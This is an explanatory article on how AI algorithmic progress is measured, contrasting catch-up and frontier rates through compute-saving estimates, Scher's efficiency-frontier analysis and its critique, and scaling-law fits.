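# Frontier and Catch-up Algorithmic Progress in AI: How Each Is Defined and Why the Rates Differ

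## Training compute, capability and the idea of compute savings

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in how developers train models, through better network designs, training procedures and data. Some authors call it software progress, because much of the improvement may come from the data. Researchers usually measure it by the computation it saves. If a model takes a third as much computation to train as it once did, training has become three times as efficient.

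Published rates of this progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly 2× to 6× a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments will remain able to restrain AI development, gives 3× to 60× a year for what appears to be a single quantity, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only the first and longest stage of training. The high end is based on models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some gains from later stages. If a model took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, matching its ability two years later would take about 10²⁴ operations at 3× a year, but fewer than 3 × 10²¹ at 60×.

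Estimates of algorithmic progress vary partly because data are limited and partly because the term covers two different quantities. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate at which the minimum computation needed to match existing models falls. Frontier algorithmic progress is the amount that better methods add each year to the capabilities of the best models anyone can train.

### Counting training compute

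Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. For a language model a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words and word fragments it processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count.

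When a developer keeps these figures private, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time, and a guess at the share of peak speed the chips achieved. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* does this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Two graphics cards ran for five to six days, which comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming they ran at a third of their peak speed. Any error in that assumed share throws the estimate off by the same proportion. Training GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

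Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula above describes pre-training. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody can work out a reliable trend for it, according to an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. As a result, much of the data pairs the finished model's capability score with a compute figure for pre-training alone.

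### How a better recipe shifts the curve

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with increasing compute, using the same training recipe (algorithms and data) each time. Capability rises with compute, and in the simplest picture it follows a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A better recipe shifts the line to the left. The size of that shift is the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which the new recipe cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability.

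If every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points on a capability scale, a developer using a new recipe with a compute-efficiency gain of 10× can either match the old model with a tenth of the compute or use the same compute as before and get a model 10 points better. Effective compute measures the second option as the amount of compute an older reference recipe would have needed to do as well, so 10²⁵ FLOP under the new recipe amount to 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

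Real models illustrate both options. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. From that difference, Epoch AI infers algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a company that trains language models, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic then scaled its recipe up tenfold and overtook every publicly available open base model at predicting text, still with about a fifth of DeepSeek's compute.

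In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho (2024) describes a choice between measuring the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance and measuring the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. The two measurements agree only if the old and new algorithms' lines are parallel when performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute. For example, two training recipes might perform equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, after which each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points under the old recipe and 12 under the new. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the old recipe has gained 40 points and the new one 48. The new recipe needs 4.6 times less compute to gain 40 points, but the old recipe needs 6.3 times more to gain 48. Both figures are correct, but the saving is easier to observe because people do train models that match old capabilities with less compute.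 Hardly anyone trains an obsolete recipe at enormous scale, so the other figure usually has to be extrapolated.

### AlexNet, 44 times cheaper

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made the standard early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their fixed target was AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the correct label was among the network's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later network designs from scratch, mostly from public code, and noted when each one reached the target. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the training set and by the number of passes.

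By 2019 a design called EfficientNet-b0 reached the target with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months over seven years, or improved roughly 1.7× a year. Hardware following the original Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period.

The 44× figure is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet came very close to its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown would have reported 30× if training had stopped there. Smoothing the newer networks' learning-rate schedules often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. The rate of savings also differed by task. In machine translation, the saving was 61× in three years.

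The same paper shaped the idea of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold. They multiplied the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

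That multiplication applies a saving measured at an old, fixed level of ability to the newest systems of the day, so it uses a catch-up rate where a frontier rate belongs. The paper describes the calculation as speculative and argues that 25× is probably too low, because the measurement can begin only once some model has reached the target and so leaves out whatever first made AlexNet possible. Matching AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, by enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing system, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, but there is no such run to measure.

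### Two frontiers

The capability frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. The efficiency frontier consists of the models that reach a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. A model can be on the efficiency frontier without being among the most capable. EfficientNet-b0, for example, set an efficiency record when trained only until it matched the accuracy AlexNet had reached seven years earlier.

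The first model to reach a given capability level is on both the capability frontier and the efficiency frontier, even if its developer trained it inefficiently, because no earlier model reached that level with less compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which later models reduce the compute needed to reach the same level. The capability frontier also advances because developers keep using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year. Estimates of frontier algorithmic progress therefore have to separate the effect of better training recipes from the effect of more compute.

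### Yardsticks for capability

Everything so far has assumed a number for capability, and there are several to choose from.

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error in predicting unseen text, so lower is better. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is loss with the logarithm undone. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for making perplexity a shared measure across companies. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the article came with the company's own loss figures. Loss has no ceiling like an exam's maximum score, and it can show abrupt changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found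 that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, across 13 OpenAI models tested on one fixed sample of the company's code.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect anything done after pre-training. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores on a broad capability index rose 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. By these figures, a measure of progress based on loss alone would miss about half of the improvement in open models.

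Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, capture the effects of post-training, but each one can distinguish between models only within a limited range of capability. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, recent models all score near 100% on an easy one, and most tests go from too hard to too easy within a few years or even months. Developers can also train models toward a popular test, which raises scores faster than usefulness.

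Indexes combine tests to try to avoid this problem. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, published by a firm that tests models independently, averaged scores on ten benchmarks in late 2025. The index is easy to understand, but it weights benchmarks equally, so a point gained on one counts as much as a point gained on any other. The firm also changes the set of benchmarks over time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which assumes that

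score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Since many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so only differences are meaningful. The method also reduces ability to one number, which does not describe some models well. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

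These capability measures can give different answers to basic questions, such as whether progress has recently sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up in four measures and found strong evidence in three of them.

### Why the threshold matters

A catch-up measurement holds performance fixed at a chosen level, and the choice of level affects the result. Epoch AI illustrates this with a study of about a hundred image-recognition models, in which the estimated pace of progress varied by about a factor of ten between easy and hard targets. Better algorithms appear to have saved little when early models can reach the target with a modest amount of extra compute, but they appear to account for nearly all the progress when the target is so hard that an old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach it. Hernandez and Brown had found no such effect,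 with doubling times of 16 and 17 months, but they compared only two levels of accuracy.

Fitting a statistical model to all performance levels at once avoids having to choose one. For the same image-recognition data, the estimated doubling time for effective compute is nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Ho notes that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a formula for how performance depends on scale that is unlikely to be exactly right. Ho adds that the aspect of performance studied also matters. Prediction error on text fell fairly steadily for years, whereas the length of text a model could handle at once grew slowly until about 2022 and then much faster.

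### Converting between units

Researchers state these rates as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or as a halving time, which is how long the required compute takes to fall by half. The orders of magnitude per year are the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. The halving time in months is 3.61 (12 times the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the orders of magnitude per year. The halving time is also the doubling time of efficiency.

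| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 0.23 | 16 months |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months |
| 16× | 1.20 | 3.0 months |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months |

The average rate of compute savings depends on the unit. If the required compute falls 10× a year at one capability level and 1,000× at another, the mean of the factors is 505×, but the mean in orders of magnitude is 2, or 100×. In any unit, annual rates extrapolated from short intervals can easily mislead. OpenAI retrained its system for Dota 2, a team video game, with a fifth of the compute after two months. At a constant pace, that would be more than 15,000× a year. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing such a figure, which reflects one team's work over a few weeks, with the rate for a whole field.

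## Catch-up algorithmic progress: definition and measurement

Catch-up algorithmic progress concerns how long it takes, after a model reaches some capability with a given amount of training compute, for another model to reach the same capability with less. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, defined it this way in December 2025. His analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and is the source of the 60× per year figure at the top of the published range.

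The catch-up rate describes a running minimum. For a capability level C and a date t, let F(C, t) be the smallest training compute of any model released by date t that scores at least C. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of F gives the rate:

log₁₀ F(C, t) ≈ a − g × t

Here t is in years, a sets the height of the line, and g is the number of orders of magnitude saved per year, so the yearly factor is 10^g.

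Anyone can observe F directly, because every value comes from a model that someone trained. Measuring it requires only a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model. No one can measure the scaled-up 2012 models that Hernandez and Brown imagined, because nobody built them. Scher points out that if someone had, later researchers could measure catch-up from them.

A running minimum can never rise, so this method cannot give a rate below 1×, and errors in the data tend to inflate the rate instead of canceling out. If an estimate of a model's compute is ten times too low, the model may set a false record and lower the line, whereas a model whose estimate is ten times too high usually just drops out of the calculation. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. He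 corrected those entries by hand.

### From model scores to a yearly rate

Scher took his compute figures from that database and used only the estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He set thresholds every 5 points, from 5 to 65, and measured the rate separately at each.

At a threshold of 20, for example, 51 models qualified. The earliest was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a score of 21.5. As the first to reach the threshold, it is on the efficiency frontier automatically. Scher kept each later model only if it had used less compute than every qualifying model before it. That left eight models, the last from July 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 8.6. Over the 28 months it covers, the line falls about 150-fold.

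The table gives the results for every threshold at which Scher could fit a line. The last column shows the results when he removed the frontier models one at a time. After each removal he recalculated the efficiency frontier, since a model that the removed one had beaten might now belong on it.

| Minimum score | Models on the efficiency frontier | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the mean | Range with one model removed |
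|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 | 9× – 22× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 | 1.2× – 10 million× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 | 8× – 13× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 | 8× – 33× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 | 50× – 320× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 | 14× – 26× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 | 21× – 9,500× |
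| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 | 9× – 17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 | 3,300× – 210,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× | 0 | – |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 | – |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7× | 0 | – |

The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, choosing the weights by judgement. He gave more weight to thresholds where many models had set efficiency records, and no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, where each line is based on two models released a few weeks apart. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

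Most of the gap between those two figures comes from the threshold of 45. It has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of the total, and without it the weighted mean would be about 25×. The median is the better summary of such scattered results because it would not change if the slope at 45 were half as steep.

The lines also cover very different lengths of time. The three that run for more than two years, at scores of 5, 15 and 20, give rates between 8.6× and 16× a year. The 30,000× figure comes from annualizing a roughly 300-fold fall in the fitted line over less than seven months. Compute requirements may fall faster at high levels of capability, progress may have sped up in 2025, or the slope may be extreme by chance because the period is so short. These data cannot separate the three explanations, because every high threshold is also recent and has a short record.

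The low thresholds have a different problem, which is that weaker models from before 2023 are mostly missing from the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate. As a result, GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. It used far more compute than was needed to score 5, so the trend line for that threshold starts too high and falls too steeply. Scher gave the lowest thresholds less weight for this reason.

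Other ways of choosing the data mostly gave rates between 10× and 100× a year:

| Models included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Confident" and "likely" compute estimates | 16× | 57× |
| All compute estimates | 70× | 55× |
| "Confident" estimates only | 13× | 47× |
| Models released from July 2024 | 17× | 71× |

Combining his results with earlier research, Scher expects about 20× a year, which is lower than his headline estimate, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He had previously believed the rate was 3× a year, but that figure covers only pre-training, and he concluded that he should have known it was too low for finished models.

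### Two Qwen models

Scher checked the trend against two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, both of them near the efficiency frontier when they came out. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and processed 18 trillion tokens in pre-training. With 10% added for post-training, its compute comes to

1.1 × 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Scher estimated its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of the older model's. In reasoning mode, it beat the older model's chat version across the benchmarks Scher compared.

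An elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months at 57× a year and a little over ten months at 16× a year, so the two models fit the higher of his two estimates well. Taken alone, they imply a rate of at least 47× a year. This is a lower bound because the newer model outperformed the older one.

This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Scher picked it partly because both models were unusually efficient. Alibaba also distilled the smaller model from larger ones, whose compute is not counted, and the smaller model generates about seven times as many tokens as the older one to complete the index's tests. But reasoning cannot explain the whole reduction in compute, because the base versions, before any post-training, already had very similar scores on a separate set of benchmarks.

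### The direct count in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*

Ho and colleagues made nearly the same measurement a few weeks before Scher, but on a different capability scale, the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They sorted models into buckets 0.3 units wide. In each bucket, they found the first model with a compute estimate, then looked for later models that had set new records for low compute, and fitted a line wherever there were at least three.

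| Capability bucket | Yearly fall in compute | Models in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 – 1.1 | 5× | 12 |
| 0.9 – 1.2 | 3× | 11 |
| 1.2 – 1.5 | 400× | 9 |
| 1.3 – 1.6 | 300× | 7 |
| 1.4 – 1.7 | 10× | 12 |
| 1.7 – 2.0 | 40× | 10 |
| 1.8 – 2.1 | 20× | 8 |
| 1.9 – 2.2 | 10× | 9 |
| 2.0 – 2.3 | 2× | 8 |
| 2.1 – 2.4 | 2× | 6 |

The median is 10× a year. The buckets overlap, so the ten measurements are not independent, and the 400× and 300× figures probably reflect many of the same models. Progress is slowest at the highest capabilities in this table, whereas in Scher's it gets faster as capability rises, up to a score of 45. This disagreement is a reason to doubt that either pattern is real.

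Unlike Scher's thresholds, a bucket also has a ceiling. If a new model uses half the compute of any earlier one and scores well above the bucket, the bucket's level can now be reached with less compute, but only Scher's method counts that model. The ceiling therefore tends to hide some catch-up progress, but it also keeps the comparison to models of similar ability.

Ho and colleagues put these results in an appendix and called the method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. They used it to check a statistical model that gave a central estimate of 6× a year. Scher found this reasoning unconvincing because the statistical model depends on a parameter estimated from just 12 models in three Llama families, fewer than the direct count uses. A critic replied in the public comments on the analysis that the wide spread of the method's results, and their sensitivity to choices that should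 not matter, were bigger problems than the size of the dataset.

### Models that overspent on compute

The critic's first objection was that the high rates came from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a threshold, the next developer can reach it with far less compute without having discovered anything. The critic suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Llama and Grok and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

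Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clear example of the effect. Anthropic released it about a week after Grok 3, and it passed the same threshold of 45 with far less compute, by the available estimates. Training efficiency had not improved that much in a week. Ho and colleagues give a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

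Scher removed one model at a time, and the results went against the critic's specific claim. Llama 3.1-405B was on the efficiency frontier at only one threshold, 25, and was not the most influential model there. Grok 3 had more influence, but without it the slope at 45 was still 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. When Scher removed both models from the whole analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model was on the frontier, gave 16× to 26×.

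The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but thought the drop to 44× was large for two models and suspected that Grok 3 accounted for all of it. The figures support that suspicion, since the gentler slope at 45 is enough to produce the entire drop. The critic also noted that the line at 25 depends heavily on EXAONE 4.0, which has only 1.2 billion parameters but reached the same threshold as the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

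### How stable the fits are

The method can only give rates above 1×, and its estimates had ranged from 1.15× to more than 10¹⁶× a year, depending on the threshold and the models included. The critic took this range as a clear sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that no one should trust the exact number, and said this was why his own interval ran from 2× to 200×. He argued that the results still supported roughly 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year over his earlier estimate of half an order of magnitude, since even the low results were mostly above 3×.

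The last column of the first table supports him on the lower end. At the eight thresholds with five or more frontier models, removing any single model never brings the rate below about 8× a year. The upper end has much weaker support. At a score of 40, removing one model can raise the rate from 16× to 17,000× a year, and at a score of 10, where the line has only three models, almost any rate is possible.

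Removing models one by one cannot reveal an error that affects all the recent ones together, and the critic named several such errors. Later developers are more likely to have trained their models toward popular benchmarks, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into later training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Each of these would make catch-up look faster than it is. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations, but he saw reasoning as a new method like any other and compared it to the arrival of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

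Ho and colleagues ran a test that bears on the first of these errors. They compared benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores with benchmarks for which none had, on the theory that companies train toward the tests they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores, compared with the roughly 0.55 units that the best models gain each year, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Training toward benchmarks to this extent would inflate catch-up rates somewhat, but not from 3× to 16×. The test can detect only training toward particular benchmarks, not a general shift in what developers train for.

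Such a shift could well affect Scher's figures, because the index he used includes tests of work with software tools, which hardly anyone had trained models for two years earlier. GPT-4 therefore scores lower than it would on the tests of its own day, and small new models surpass it more easily. Scher defends the choice by saying that people care about the tasks they now use AI for. His rate therefore measures how quickly the compute needed for today's useful abilities falls, which could be faster than the rate for abilities in general. Some of the older models' scores on the index were also estimates, though starting the analysis in July 2024, after most of those models had appeared, hardly changed the median.

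### Missing closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish enough for anyone to estimate their models' compute with confidence, so many of the best models are missing from the data. Their absence could bias the measured rate in either direction. If Scher had been able to include OpenAI's o1, it would have reached Grok 3's tier first, plausibly with less compute. Grok 3 might then never have joined the efficiency frontier, and the slope at 45 would have been gentler. Including a small closed model that set a later efficiency record would instead have made a slope steeper. The critic expected this second effect to be more common, which would make the true rate higher than the measured one.

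By the end, the critic agreed that catch-up progress was well above 3× a year and called rates of 16× to 26× reasonable, if perhaps slightly high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a little more cautious. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

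### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate. The critic replied that settling a bet would take too much time to be worthwhile and made a forecast instead. Both predicted the least training compute that any model would have needed to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 65.9 on the index in Scher's data.

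| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² – 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

The critic added that a forecast of index scores would probably overstate catch-up progress as the critic understood it, for the reasons already given.

The date has passed, and neither forecaster appears to have published a result. The main obstacle is that the index has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version Scher used ended in December 2025. Only three of its ten benchmarks were still in the index on the forecast date, and the firm had removed or replaced those too by November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from two versions may differ as much because of the tests as because of the models.

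Read literally, the forecasts now set a far higher bar than either person had in mind. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the best models scored 50 or below after the January 2026 revision. In June, after another revision, Claude Fable 5 led with 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score fell even though the model had not changed. Two online model directories that republish Artificial Analysis's data list it at 32.9 (Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*) and 25.4 (LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)*), apparently from successive versions of the index.

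The starting score of 65.9 is doubtful too. Both directories list the model's results on the ten original benchmarks, and these average about 57. Scher may have used the score of a successor with almost the same name, since Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* gives that model's release date as 1 December 2025, two weeks before he last updated his data. Such a mix-up would hardly affect his measured rates, because he gave the highest thresholds no weight in the mean, and leaving out the line at 60 moves the median only from 16× to 17×. It would matter for the forecasts, because a score of 65 would then have been well above the level reached with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

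It would be fairer to look at the least compute used to train any model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same tests. Many small models now outperform it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, about twice the lower of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's two listed scores. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If all 27 billion parameters are active and Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, pre-training alone took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside both intervals. To match Scher's central figure, the model could have been trained on only 1.2 trillion tokens. A weaker model trained with less compute could still match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so Qwen 3.8 27B cannot prove either forecast wrong.

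The Epoch Capabilities Index may offer a way to settle the question, because it places models on a common scale even when the benchmarks change. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144. That score ranked tenth of 142 models at the model's release and now ranks 100th of 242. Someone would still have to estimate the training compute of the smaller models that have passed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

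## Frontier algorithmic progress: definition and measurement

Frontier algorithmic progress is the part of the capability frontier's advance that comes from better recipes rather than larger training runs. A small model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with less compute counts as catch-up progress, but it does not advance the frontier.

There are two ways to express it. Write C(F, r) for the capability that recipe r reaches with training compute F. Suppose last year's best model used compute F₀ and recipe r₀, and this year's used F₁ and r₁. One measure is the capability gained at fixed compute:

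C(F₁, r₁) − C(F₁, r₀)

The other is the extra compute the old recipe would have needed to reach today's best capability. That is the factor G for which

C(G × F₁, r₀) = C(F₁, r₁)

The new model's effective compute, with the old recipe as the reference, is G × F₁. Both measures depend on how the old recipe would perform at a scale where nobody has trained it.

### An old recipe at today's scale

To measure G directly, a developer would have to train a model with an obsolete recipe, using more compute than the best current model took. If G were 6 and the current model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the experiment would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No developer has a reason to pay for this, because the resulting model would be no better than one that already exists.

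The experiment is also hard to define. Scaling up GPT-3's recipe to use 10,000 times the compute, with parameters and training tokens growing equally, would mean 17.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. A developer who collected and filtered the extra text with current methods would no longer be using the 2020 recipe. Similarly, settings that worked for GPT-3 might fail in a network 100 times as large, and someone would have to decide whether retuning them is part of scaling up or an improvement to the recipe.

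Scaling experiments avoid the cost by working at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly documented model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two at several levels of compute and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This gives a measured curve for each old recipe. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so applying the curves to frontier models means extrapolating across at least six orders of magnitude. Any innovation whose benefit changes with scale would make the extrapolation less accurate.

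Researchers can calculate the gain from some single innovations with a published formula instead of running an experiment. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculates that a better balance was worth a 2× to 4× compute saving for the frontier models of the time, depending on their size.

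A third approach fits a statistical formula to existing models trained at many dates and scales. The formula then estimates the missing value for an old recipe at a new scale.

### A baseline from 231 language models

The historical estimate of about 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and seven colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The calculation required each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss on standard samples of Wikipedia or newspaper text, which they had for 231 models. The models date from 2012 to 2023.

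Ho and Besiroglu started from the formula that Hoffmann's group had published:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the loss from finite training data. The other letters are constants.

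They then replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow over time even if the real numbers stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates estimated by fitting the model. If effective parameters double every two years, a billion-parameter network from 2020 performs as well as a two-billion-parameter network from 2018 trained on the same data.

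Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If each doubled every 17 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.5 months. The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months (5.3× to 1.8× a year). Over the whole period, growth in compute improved language models more than algorithmic progress did.

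For that figure, Ho and Besiroglu used at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to be similar. This limit removed about 50 models from the main analysis. They usually left out E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and they found that omitting it made no practical difference to the doubling time.

The paper presents the result as a fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is a catch-up rate. But in this formula, a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor for models of every size. The factor by which a new recipe reduces the compute needed for an old level of performance therefore equals the factor by which an old recipe would need more compute to reach a new level. The catch-up and frontier rates are equal by assumption, and people have used the 3× figure for both.

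The data neither support nor rule out that assumption. Ho and Besiroglu tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation. Some alternatives let the exponents α and β differ or change over time, so that a better recipe could be worth more at larger scales. These did nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91%. The dataset also includes many ordinary research models, so the rate describes the typical recipes of each date more than those behind the best models.

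### Capability as compute plus recipe

Ho and colleagues extended the approach to finished models, using the capability scale they had built from benchmark scores. Their formula for a model's capability is

C = k × ln F + b

F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k determines how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the recipe.

Estimating k requires models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Meta's Llama models come close, because Meta trains each family in several sizes with much the same methods. The 12 Llama models in the analysis gave k = 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability. By this measure, the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is equivalent to using about 500 times as much compute.

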